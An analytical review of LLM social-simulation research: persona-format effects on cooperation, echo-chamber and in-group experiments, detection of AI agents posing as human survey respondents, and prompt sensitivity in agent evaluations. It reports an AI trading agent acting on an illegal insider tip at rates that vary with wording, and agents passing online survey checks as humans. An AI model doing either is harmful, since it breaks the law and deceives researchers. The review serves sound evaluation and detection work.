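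These results do not show which of the three views is correct. Agents that open with human-like amounts could share people's expectations, remember published averages or have a habit of giving half. A better experiment would show the first player a record of the partner's past exchanges with other people and vary the share the partner returned, for example 0%, 30%, 40% and 60%. Each version would need a matching dictator game so that researchers could subtract the amount given out of generosity, as Cox did. People would also need to play every version.

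The step from 30% to 40% is the most informative because sending becomes profitable once the partner returns more than a third. An agent that maximises expected earnings would jump from sending nothing to sending everything. People would probably increase their transfers more gradually, and an agent that resembles them should follow the same curve. An agent that only imitates people might send about half regardless of the partner's record.

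A small rewording would test imitation more directly. If the experimenter cuts the money to a third instead of tripling it, sending loses money even when the partner returns everything. People should send much less, while an agent that relies on the familiar instructions would still send about half. An agent with a fixed habit of giving half might do the same. To tell these two apart, researchers could replace the whole story, for instance with a farmer who lends seed to a neighbour and may get part of the harvest. An agent with the habit should still give about half, but one that relies on its memory of the published game might not.

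The same design can test the effects of memory and partner type. Researchers would lengthen the record from 3 exchanges to 80 while keeping the share returned the same, or describe the same partner as a person, an algorithm or another agent. In separate runs, they would ask what share the agent expects to get back. If the partner's record raises the agent's expectation but not its transfers, the transfers do not measure trust.

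## Whether cooperation and group behaviour persist when the simulation is altered

When agents interact, each one's answers become part of the others' prompts. A small effect on one agent can therefore grow or disappear as the agents respond to each other.

Suppose an agent plays ten rounds of a game in which it can cooperate or defect. It cooperates until its partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game. A new prompt makes it defect without provocation 5% of the time. Against a partner that always cooperates, its cooperation falls from 100% to 95%. Against a copy of itself, it falls to about 65%, because one defection by either player soon ends all cooperation.

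In other groups, an agent that departs from the common behaviour has a reason to return to it. For example, if agents earn points for choosing the same word as their partner, an agent that tries a new word loses points.

### The same persona as a paragraph, a list or a table

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, the players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The persona described a strategic player who wants to maximise long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a two-column table, and ran each version 30 times.

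When two copies of a model played each other, they cooperated less when given the list than when given the paragraph. The difference was 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2 (23% versus 98%), about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2.

The team's follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), compares these differences with the effect of the same change on an agent that plays against simple programs. One program always cooperates, one always defects, one chooses at random and one copies the agent's previous move. The effect of interaction is

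A = S(copy) − S(programs)

where S is the size of the change in cooperation, averaged over the four programs in the second term. A positive A means that the effect is larger between copies. The table gives S in percentage points, with slightly revised figures for the list.

| Model | List instead of paragraph, against programs | List instead of paragraph, against a copy | Table instead of paragraph, against programs | Table instead of paragraph, against a copy |
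|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27 | 75 | 59 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32 | 78 | 43 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 | 36 | 7 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The list's effect on GPT-5.2 nearly tripled when the model played a copy of itself instead of a program that always cooperates, while the table's effect almost vanished. With the list, GPT-5.2 defected in about 27% of rounds against the program and 77% against its copy. With the table, it earned 2 points more per round against the program than it did with the paragraph. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5, so the table must have turned an agent that always cooperated into one that always defected. Yet two agents with the table cooperated about 97% of the time. A researcher who tested only single agents would have expected the table to reduce cooperation more than the list.

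Part of this contrast may come from the instructions. The prompt described a program as following a fixed policy and a copy as another model with the same prompt. An agent that knows it faces a copy may expect the copy to choose as it does. A therefore combines the effect of interaction with the effect of this information. Comparing first moves, when the players have nothing to react to yet, would help separate the two effects.

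The results contain a sign of feedback. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's 75-point drop runs from 62 to 88, which implies a standard deviation of about 35 points between runs. That is close to the roughly 42 points expected if each pair with the list had either cooperated throughout or never cooperated, so many pairs probably settled into either cooperating or not cooperating.

The three personas also differ slightly in wording. The paragraph ends with "while staying competitive", whereas the list and the table each have a separate line about staying "strategic and competitive". This extra emphasis could explain Gemini's results, since its cooperation fell by the same amount with the list and the table. But the list and the table use nearly the same words, so wording cannot explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude cooperated far more with the table. No people played these versions, but it would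 be surprising if bullet points cut people's cooperation from 98% to 23%.

### Moral language and the record of past moves

Ye and colleagues then kept the paragraph persona and changed the description of the game. A moral version, which offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points compared with the standard description. In the follow-up with the other models, cooperation changed by +1 point for Claude, −9 for Gemini and +2 for DeepSeek, and only DeepSeek's change was significant. People might also cooperate more when the alternative is called exploitation, so GPT-5.2's response may be human-like.

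GPT-5.2's cooperation rose 19 points from the standard description to the moral one, so it can have been at most 81% under the standard description. In the persona experiment, with the same paragraph persona but a different neutral description of the game, it was 98%. The two neutral descriptions therefore gave results at least 17 points apart, almost as large a gap as that between the standard and moral versions, although the researchers did not set out to test this. One possible reason is that the standard description told the agent to maximise its total points, whereas the prompt in the persona experiment asked for a reasonable action.

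The format of the agents' memory made little difference when Ye and colleagues showed past moves as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics. The largest difference was 6 points in GPT-5.2 and 14 in Gemini, though Gemini's was not significant. Liu and colleagues varied how many past rounds the agents could see and found that the length of the history can matter much more.

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports more stable behaviour. The models tested did well in prisoner's dilemma-type games and badly in games that require coordination, and this pattern held up in robustness checks. The two findings are compatible, because a model's cooperation rate can change a lot while the model remains better at one type of game than another.

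### Business partners and friends

Earlier work had already found large effects of framing on cooperation. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 make one-off decisions in five settings, 300 times for each game and setting. One setting was a business meeting between two chief executives, and another was a conversation between two friends looking for a compromise. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, reconstructed the cooperation rates for these two settings from the published charts, so the figures are approximate.

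In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 cooperated in 0% of decisions in the business setting and 98.7% of decisions between friends. The rates were 3.3% and 91.3% for LLaMa-2, and 8.7% and 32.3% for GPT-3.5. But in a game where cooperating is best whatever the other player does, GPT-4 cooperated every time in both settings. Lorè and Heydari concluded that GPT-4 mostly followed the structure of the game, with the conversation between friends as the main exception. The large gap in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore not typical of how framing affects GPT-4.

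Caring about a friend can make cooperation sensible. With the payoffs that Ye and colleagues used, anyone who values a friend's point at more than two-thirds of their own does best by cooperating, whatever the friend does. People also play the prisoner's dilemma differently when it is presented as a Wall Street game instead of a community game. But Lorè and Heydari told the models to maximise their own gains. When they asked GPT-4 to explain its choice, it wrote that the friends would decide only once, so the choice was a significant sign of the trust between them. GPT-4's near-unanimity is less human-like, since the people in Mei and colleagues' data were almost evenly split.

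### An echo chamber of 100 agents

Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network in which 100 agents discussed whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. Each agent had a short biography and a fixed opinion, so the simulation could show who interacts with whom but not how opinions change. In each of 15 rounds, active agents saw recent posts from their neighbours in the network and could post, repost, reply or do nothing.

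The main measure was assortativity, which compares the share of reposts and replies within the same opinion group with the share expected by chance:

r = (observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share)

A value of 0 means that agents ignore opinion when choosing whom to respond to, and 1 means that they respond only to their own group.

Some changes to the simulation should affect the result. Agents that start with more like-minded neighbours see more like-minded posts, and which group holds the best-connected positions, or hubs, should also matter. Rewriting the persona should make no difference. Ye and colleagues also classify the activity rate, memory window and feed length as details that should not decide the conclusion. This is debatable, since people might behave differently on a platform that shows them more posts. The table gives results for GPT-5.2 from both papers.

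| Change | Should it matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More like-minded neighbours, in two steps | Yes | r rose from 0.14 to 0.25 and 0.29 |
| Different groups in the hubs | Yes | r did not change significantly, but the share of responses within groups ranged from 69% to 76% |
| Persona as prose instead of bullets | No | r fell by 0.19 |
| Agents active in 50% of rounds instead of 30% | Debatable | No significant change in the first paper; r rose by 0.07 in the second |
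| Memory window of four rounds instead of two | Debatable | No significant change in either paper |
| Feed of up to 10 posts instead of 5 | Debatable | r rose by 0.03 in the first paper and 0.001 in the second |

Changing the persona's format had a larger effect than moving from the least to the most like-minded network. GPT-5.2 responded to other groups more often when the persona was written in prose, possibly because the prose version put the agent's opinion into words, while the bulleted version gave it as a number from −2 to 2. In the other three models, changing the format moved r by less than 0.04.

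With a modest increase in like-minded neighbours, the share of responses within groups rose from 46% to 54%, which Ye and colleagues say was enough to produce an echo chamber. But 50% is not a meaningful threshold here, because there were three opinion groups and the paper's two measures together imply that chance alone would produce about 35% to 39%. Even the least like-minded network was above that level.

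The effects of activity and feed length changed between the two papers, although the model and settings were the same. The second paper used stricter statistical tests, but the estimates also changed, so effects of a few hundredths are weak evidence. The feed result can be explained by the fact that raising the limit to 10 posts would have added little for most agents. An average agent had eight neighbours, each active in 30% of rounds, so they produced at most about five posts in the two rounds the agent could see.

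### Favouring one's own group

People tend to favour their own group even when the division is arbitrary. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* gives the example of groups split by preference for the painter Klee or Kandinsky. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do the same. They randomly split 64 GPT-4o mini agents, playing school students, into two groups. Each agent divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave both students equal points, and lower-numbered columns favoured the student from the agent's own group.

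The researchers used three sets of payoffs. For each point one student gained, the other lost about two points in the first set, one in the second, and about half a point in the third. The table shows the average column chosen.

| Students receiving points | Costs about two points | Costs one point | Costs about half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from each group, all agents | 4.67 | 4.17 | 2.84 |
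| Both from the agent's own group | 6.78 | 6.84 | 6.78 |
| Both from the other group | 6.72 | 6.88 | 6.47 |
| One from each group, other group human | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |

Agents clearly favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of agents. The last set of payoffs exaggerates this preference, because an agent choosing only to raise the total would also avoid the middle column. That column takes 2 points from each student, while column 1 gives one student 19 and takes 14 from the other. The first set is better evidence because agents favoured their own group even though this lowered the total. When Wang and colleagues swapped the rows of the second set, the preference followed the group rather than the row position.

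The prompt stated that the agents' own outcomes depended on what others gave them, so they may have favoured their group strategically, to get similar treatment. The preference also grew over repeated trials. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the written reflections that the agents stored and reread. An agent's earlier answers can thus amplify a bias even when no one else replies.

The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human, and it returned when the agents doubted this. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly but apply it only when they believe they are dealing with people. All these results come from one older model. Others may behave differently, since in-group bias varied widely between the models Malberg and colleagues tested.

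### Conventions and committed minorities

A group can also develop a preference that its members do not show at the start. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this with the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they differ. Agents see their last five interactions, but the prompt does not mention that they belong to a larger group.

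Groups of 24 agents agreed on one letter out of ten within 15 rounds when they ran on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and took longer on Llama 2. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. The agents' strategy was simple. In one test with two letters, Llama 3.1 kept its letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. Programs with similarly simple rules also reach agreement, so agreement among models is weak evidence that they resemble people.

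More surprisingly, some letters won more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. With Q and M as the options, Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time in its first interaction, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. The preference came from how agents responded to mismatches, and repeated interaction turned it into a convention. After two mismatches in a row, agents whose partner had just chosen M chose M next 84.8% of the time, while those whose partner had just chosen Q chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

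Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because it did not appear when they tested agents with no history. But each agent already had the bias in how it responded to particular histories. A researcher can detect it without a group by giving a single agent invented histories and checking whether its answers change when the two letters are swapped. Interactions within the group produced the histories that revealed the bias, and then amplified it.

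The researchers then added agents that always used a different letter from the established one. Experiments with people suggest that such a committed minority can overturn a convention once it makes up about 25% of the group. The models also gave way to a large enough committed group, but the share required ranged from 2% in Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% in Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the group had adopted. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

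In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the rules of the naming game tilt agents towards agreement, and that models could produce the same results if they had learned about such games in training. Ashery and colleagues answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they chose a standard game on purpose, and that the objection overlooks the collective bias and the tipping points. The criticism is strong for agreement itself but weaker for the other results. Training on text about the naming game would be unlikely to make a model prefer M to Q, and a model that had memorised the human experiments should have a tipping point near 25%.

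### Testing for a social process

A group pattern reflects a social process only if it depends on how the agents respond to one another. The most direct test is to remove those responses. GPT-5.2 agents with the paragraph persona nearly always cooperated. Researchers could record their moves and replay them to agents with the list persona, describing the partner in the same words as in the live game. If the list agents still defected 77% of the time, the persona alone would explain the result. If they defected much less, the rest of the effect would come from the agents reacting to each other.

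Simulated cooperation should also change when the relevant social structure changes. In a fixed network, people meet the same neighbours repeatedly, which can make cooperation worthwhile. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that agents did not distinguish between fixed networks and groups in which everyone mixes. They responded less to others than people do and often fell into a self-generated two-step cycle. A simulation with these agents might produce a plausible level of cooperation, but it could not explain how networks support cooperation among people.

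Replaying moves and changing the network would show that the agents' interaction matters, but not that it works as it does among people. To test that in the naming game, researchers could have people and several models play with the same letters and committed minorities, swap the letters in half of the groups, and vary the layout of the agents' prompts. If a model's tipping point stayed close to people's across letters and layouts, the simulation would be capturing something about how conventions change. If it shifted with the letters or the layout while people's did not, the set-up would be a better explanation of the model's behaviour.

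## Telling agents from people by their biases

Most human benchmarks for judging agents come from people who are paid small amounts to answer questions online, and agents can now answer the same questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys with answers that standard quality checks did not distinguish from a person's. If such answers enter a dataset unnoticed, researchers will mistake a model's tendencies for human ones, and some of their comparisons between agents and people will be between agents and other agents.

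Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, distinguish three forms of this "LLM pollution":

- partial mediation, in which a person uses a model for part of a study, for example to translate the instructions or word an answer
- full delegation, in which an agent completes the whole study with little or no human oversight
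- spillover, in which people behave differently because they expect models to be involved, even when none are.

Spillover could affect a trust game if players send less money because they suspect that their anonymous partner is a program. Screening out agents would not remove this problem, because people gave all the answers.

Partial mediation is hard to measure. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question, but copying does not prove that someone used a model. Software that detects machine-written text cannot help when the answer is a number or a choice between options. Guntuku (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, linked workers' donated ChatGPT histories to a research platform's records. Half of the AI-assisted submissions involved answers of this kind, which the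 platform's detector for open-ended text did not cover. Questions about cognitive biases usually have short answers too, so they might help detect AI use where text detectors can't.

### Eleven questions and a random forest

*Just Be Human* (Dgani, Geva and Goldstein) tests this idea with 11 questions from earlier work on biases. One is the lives-saved version of the disease problem. In another, respondents read that the researcher randomly drew the number 65, then estimate what percentage of African countries are in the United Nations. In others, they say how many committees of two can be formed from ten people, or whether a sure loss of $800 is better than an 85% chance of losing $1,000.

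They recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded 86, mostly for taking longer than 15 minutes or failing an attention check, which left 914. They collected 2,374 sets of answers from 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Another 200 sets came from their copy of the question-answering part of Westwood's system, which played a different invented person each time.

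The classifier was a random forest, a standard method that trains many decision trees on random samples of the data and combines their votes. It received only the 11 answers, without response times or the order of the questions. To check whether it could recognise unfamiliar models, the researchers left out one of the 13 systems and a thirteenth of the people, trained the classifier on the rest, and tested it on those left out. They repeated this until every system had been left out once.

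The researchers measured success by AUC, a score for how well a classifier separates two groups, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The mean was 0.993, so for a randomly chosen agent and person, the classifier would rate the agent as more agent-like 99.3% of the time. The AUC was 0.983 for Westwood's system, which was built to pass as human. When the researchers kept only the three most useful questions in each round, the mean was still 0.993.

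### A different pattern, not an absence of bias

The classifier learns which answers, alone or in combination, are more common among agents than among people, without labelling any answer as biased or unbiased. If people have biases, an agent with none would be easy to recognise, and so would an agent with much stronger ones.

Even an agent that always gave the most common human answer could stand out. Suppose 60% of people give the most common answer to each of the 11 questions, and their answers to different questions are independent. Only about 0.4% of people (0.6¹¹) would then give the most common answer every time. The agent would pass the behavioural Turing test by Mei and colleagues, but a classifier trained on examples that included similar agents could identify it while wrongly flagging very few people.

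Good separation also doesn't show that agents lack human-like biases. Dgani and colleagues used only one condition of each experiment, so their data can't be used to measure bias effects, which are differences between conditions. An agent might choose the certain programme 100% of the time when the disease problem mentions lives saved, and 50% of the time when it mentions deaths. Its bias effect would be 50 points, the same as among Tversky and Kahneman's students, but its answers to the lives-saved version would still differ from theirs. The high AUC is consistent with models having stable tendencies of their own, but it doesn't rule out that their bias effects resemble people's.

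Some of the questions may reveal agents through knowledge instead of bias. Ten people can form 45 committees of two, and African countries make up 28% of the United Nations' members. A model can calculate the first number and may remember the second, while most people have to guess. If these questions account for much of the detector's accuracy, it relies partly on agents being better than most people at arithmetic and general knowledge. Researchers could check this by leaving out every question with a correct answer.

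### Does the detector survive a change of wording?

Dgani and colleagues ran a good test of whether the classifier works on new models. They trained it on nine older models and tested it on the three newest, which gave an AUC of 0.991. The AUC was 0.99 when they also removed from the training set any older models from the same developer as the one being tested. The differences the classifier detects between these models and people have therefore lasted through at least one change of model generation.

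The researchers used only one wording for each question, so they did not test robustness to wording. They note that future work could examine other wordings. Most of the questions closely follow famous experiments that models may remember, so the models' answers could change with the wording. People's answers might change too. If the classifier failed on new wordings, agents and people might have become more alike, or they might still differ in ways the classifier had not learned. To find out which, researchers would have to give the new wordings to both groups and compare the old classifier with one trained on the new answers.

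The human sample was also narrow. Everyone spoke English as a first language, had completed at least 20 tasks on Prolific and had an approval rate of at least 95%. People who read English less fluently might misunderstand some questions, and nobody knows whether the classifier would then label them as agents. Nobody knows how it would label careless people either, because the researchers excluded those who failed the attention check.

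The 12 models answered each question in a separate conversation, and the researchers combined the answers into sets afterwards. An agent in a real survey would see its earlier answers and might try to be consistent with them. Only Westwood's system answered all 11 questions in one session, and the paper describes personas only for that system. The detector's AUC of 0.983 on that system is therefore a better guide than the mean AUC to how it would perform against agents that try to pass as human.

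### Agents with adjustable biases

A detector of this kind works only as long as agents' answers differ from people's, and developers can change an agent's biases. Liu, Shang and Jin (2025), in *CoBRA*, present a tool that sets the strength of four biases: framing, confirmation bias, deference to authority and the tendency to follow the majority. They built it for social simulations because personas had proved unreliable. Only one of the four models they tried was, as they had expected, less susceptible to framing when playing an economist than when playing a pharmacist.

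CoBRA gives the agent a classic experiment with five answer options, scored from 0 for the least biased to 4 for the most biased. The average score is the agent's bias index. An agent that splits its answers evenly between the two most biased options has an index of 3.5. The tool adjusts the prompt, the model's internal activity or its parameters until the index reaches the target. In the disease problem, adjusting the internal activity moved the index by an average of 3.92 points, almost the entire scale. Liu and colleagues also set each bias in one experiment and measured it in another, and the tool made different models behave more alike.

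A model's biases can therefore be changed. But using CoBRA to change them would not necessarily make an agent's answers to the 11 questions pass as a person's. Of CoBRA's four biases, only framing clearly overlaps with the questions, and CoBRA measures it differently. In its version of the disease problem, the agent chooses between saving 200 of 600 people and letting 400 die, which are the same outcome. In the *Just Be Human* version, the agent chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble, so it could change its answer to one version and not the other. Agents would also have to vary as people do across all 11 answers at once, while CoBRA sets one average at a time.

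Liu and colleagues say that an agent that matches people's behaviour does not necessarily have the human bias internally. This hardly matters for detection, because if an agent's answers had the same distribution as people's, no classifier could distinguish the agent from people using the answers alone, however different the processes behind them.

### How many people would the detector wrongly flag?

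Even an accurate detector can flag more people than agents if agents are rare. The supplement to *Just Be Human* reports a false-positive rate of 1.31% at 95% recall, where recall is the share of positives that the detector finds. If agents are the positives and make up 100 of 10,000 respondents, the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1.31% of the 9,900 people, or about 130, so 58% of the 225 flagged respondents would be people.

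In general, the share of flagged respondents who are people is

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + tq]

where q is the share of agents among all respondents, f is the share of people the detector flags and t is the share of agents it catches.

The supplement does not state whether a positive is an agent or a person. If a positive is a person, then at 95% recall the detector accepts 95% of people, flags the other 5%, and lets through 1.31% of agents. The table gives the number of people wrongly flagged among 10,000 respondents, with their share of all flagged respondents in brackets. The middle column uses the 2.61% rate from the stricter test, in which the classifier had seen neither newer models nor older ones from the same developer.

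| Agents among 10,000 respondents | Positive is an agent, main test | Positive is an agent, stricter test | Positive is a person, main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 131 (93%) | 261 (96%) | 500 (98%) |
| 100 | 130 (58%) | 258 (73%) | 495 (83%) |
| 1,000 | 118 (11%) | 235 (20%) | 450 (31%) |

These rates are averages over all the tested models, most of which were not trying to pass as human. The detector might do worse against agents that were.

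Losing 130 people out of 9,900 would do little harm to most studies, but denying payment to everyone the detector flagged would be unfair. Excluding people because they answer like agents could also distort studies of human biases. If these tend to be the people who can calculate the number of committees, the remaining sample would look worse at arithmetic than the population.

Testing a flagged person again with the same questions would add little, since they would probably give similar answers. A worker's record across many studies would be more useful. Guntuku found that AI assistance appeared in only 1% of submissions, and that 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. Most of these workers were probably using a chatbot for help rather than running an agent, but if delegation to agents is similarly concentrated, checking a small group of workers could catch much of it.

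### How common are agents in real surveys?

Estimates of how many respondents are agents differ widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Its automated check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on each of the other platforms. The flagged answers looked more like those of older scripted bots than those of language models. Differences in the quality of human respondents across types of platform affected the data several times more than agents or AI-assisted answers did.

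According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific funded this study and employs two of its authors. Prolific's check made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not made its check available to outside researchers. The trial shows only that the check catches agents the researchers ran themselves, and the count might not include agents built to avoid detection.

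Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed their tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. If the tests catch every agent, and people online fail them no more often than people tested in person, then between about 4% and 40% of respondents were agents. The second assumption is doubtful, because people hurrying through a survey at home may be less careful than people in a room with a researcher, and some of those who failed may have been careless people.

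Some researchers consider people a larger problem than bots. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman describes tracing respondents on Mechanical Turk who had a history of poor answers. When shown pictures of objects such as an aubergine, 96% of them used the Indian English name instead of the American one. Litman's team then interviewed such respondents by video and concluded that they were people abroad who took surveys for money and often knew little English.

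The team also noted that these respondents guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, and took this as a sign of human thinking. This was reasonable evidence against simple scripts, but it would be weak evidence against a language model, since nearly every model that Malberg and colleagues tested showed anchoring. The video interviews are much more convincing evidence that the respondents were human. A bias detector would rightly classify them as human and so would not keep them out.

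Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue in *Reply to Westwood* (2026) that Westwood's result has been overstated. Completing a survey from a link is much easier than running an account on a managed panel, where an agent would need a credible history and have to avoid checks across many studies. Westwood agrees that people rushing through surveys are probably still the most common source of fraud, but thinks groups that sell accounts could build similar tools.

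Many of those who consider agents rare have ties to survey companies. Litman co-founded one, and two of the reply's authors have worked for or advised Prolific. However, Xu and Malkin, who work at a university, also found no agents operating a browser among the 250 respondents in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Even with a perfect test, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. They did find plenty of partial mediation, with AI-assisted answers ranging from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Full delegation is therefore probably rare on the better panels, so the first two rows of the table are the relevant ones.

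Dgani and colleagues did not test their detector on people who use a model for only some of their answers. A person who asks a chatbot only about the committees would give ten human answers and one from a model, and the detector might well accept the set. In online polling more broadly, Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that removing bogus respondents generally improves a poll, but that no single method of finding them reliably solves the problem.

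### Tests of memory, vision and process

Another way to recognise agents is to set tasks that they do too well. Schug and Lake (2026), in *Are they human?*, used serial recall, in which participants see a list and repeat it in order. People make mistakes on longer lists because their working memory is limited. By modelling the answers, Schug and Lake could distinguish people from language models, even models instructed to imitate human memory limits.

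In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while all the models repeated 20 without error. Telling a model to act like a human participant made no difference on this task. But when the researchers forced a model to answer from a store of only four short notes, its scores became much more human-like. Its pattern of forgetting often still differed from people's, so a detector should examine which items a respondent gets wrong as well as how many. A person who writes the list down will also look like a machine on a memory test.

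Affonso's *Brief Commentary* (2026) instead uses the limits of models to detect agents. Its six "cognitive traps" are visual questions that people find easy and agents find hard. They caught 97.1% of 526 agents and flagged 4.1% of 1,007 people, while ordinary attention checks caught only 2.3% of the agents. Future models may overcome any particular trap, although tests of 34 models released over two years suggest that new designs also bring new weaknesses.

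The traps would work well as a second check. If they were used alone on 10,000 respondents, 100 of them agents, they would flag about 97 agents and 406 people. If they were used only on the 225 respondents that the bias questions flagged in the first example, they would flag about 92 agents and 5 people. The second estimate assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true for people who struggle with written English or with screens.

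The way a respondent completes a task can also help distinguish agents from people. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 13 of the tasks, agents and people scored about equally well. A classifier that used only these scores had a mean AUC of 0.55, barely better than chance. A classifier that used measures of process, such as whether a player switches decks after a loss, reached 0.88. Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that verifies whether users are human, so they have an interest in this result.

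Rmus and colleagues also tested models trained on human behaviour, which Dgani and colleagues did not. On three of the tasks, a classifier accepted as human 44% of runs by Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, and at most 20% of runs by the ordinary agents. Rmus and colleagues then trained other models to match people's process measures directly. The average difference from people fell to 0.22 standard deviations on the tasks used in training, half of Centaur's 0.44, but was 0.66 on other tasks. Three tasks are too few to show how far such training can go, but the results suggest that agents can learn to pass a fixed, published test much more easily than one whose tasks keep changing.

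## What perturbation results mean for evaluating agents

Suppose a company runs an agent 300 times with one prompt, and the agent never breaks the law. The company can conclude that the agent would break the law in fewer than about 1% of runs with that prompt, but it still would not know what the agent does when the wording changes.

Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, show how much small changes to a prompt can affect an agent's behavior. They used a scenario from an earlier study of deception, in which an AI trading agent at a struggling company receives an illegal tip about a merger. They compared the original text with 36 versions that changed names, wording or formatting, and ran each version 300 times on each of seven models. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 always refused to trade on the tip. Three of the other four models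 never used it under some versions and used it in 70% to 88% of runs under others. Llama 3.3 70B used it in 43% of runs when the company was called Meridian Partners and 88% when it was called Phoenix Asset Management. With 300 runs per name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 8 points.

Changes to the wording had the largest effects on average, but some of them also changed the situation. In one rewrite, a merger that will make the stock "skyrocket" becomes an acquisition after which the stock "should jump significantly". This is a weaker temptation, so an agent might reasonably respond differently. Changing the company names is a cleaner test because it leaves the temptation the same.

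All four models that used the tip used it more often with the original text than with the rewordings on average. Henselmans and Prinzhorn suggest that the original may contain subtle cues, or that the models learned the behaviour from the published study. The second explanation would fit the view that models imitate familiar text.

### Rankings, scores and judges

Prompt choice can also reverse comparisons between models. In the cognitive tests by de Langis and colleagues, six open models completed five tasks under 30 versions of the prompt. For cases in which one model beat another by at least 10 percentage points, the researchers calculated how often the loser won by at least as much under a different version. For Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, this happened 16% of the time. Some of these reversals may be noise, since the task of responding to the middle letter had only 32 strings per version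 and a difference of four answers was enough for a 10-point lead.

Rigid scoring can make models look more sensitive to prompt format than they are. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt formats. They scored the answers conventionally, which for multiple-choice questions means comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options, and then had another model judge whether each written answer matched the correct one. With the second method, the average rank correlation between formats on a set of science questions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models, so the formats ranked the models in nearly the same order. On a harder set, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. When people checked a sample of answers, 27% of the questions still had a correct answer under some formats and a wrong one under others. Scoring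 therefore explains much of the instability, but not all.

The same problem can affect games. Ye and colleagues recorded a defection whenever their program could not read a reply, so a persona layout that produced more malformed replies would appear to reduce cooperation. Malformed replies are unlikely to explain a 76-point gap in a current model, but reporting their frequency for each layout would show whether they do.

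Using a model as the judge adds another prompt that can affect the result. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the judge consistently labeled a higher share of answers as harmful under instructions that called it a "seasoned content safety specialist" than under instructions that called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The experiment had no correct labels for comparison, so it is unknown which instructions were more accurate. Trust games and most bias experiments don't need a judge model when the agent answers with a number or picks an option.

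A new wording can change the order of the models, the size of their scores, or both. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the novelty of models' descriptions of alien creatures, measures these changes separately, using a rank correlation and the average change in score. Suppose three agents have bias effects of 10, 30 and 50 points under one wording, and 30, 50 and 70 under another. The ranking is the same, so a company could still choose the least biased agent. But if people show a 50-point effect, the third agent would match them only under the first wording.

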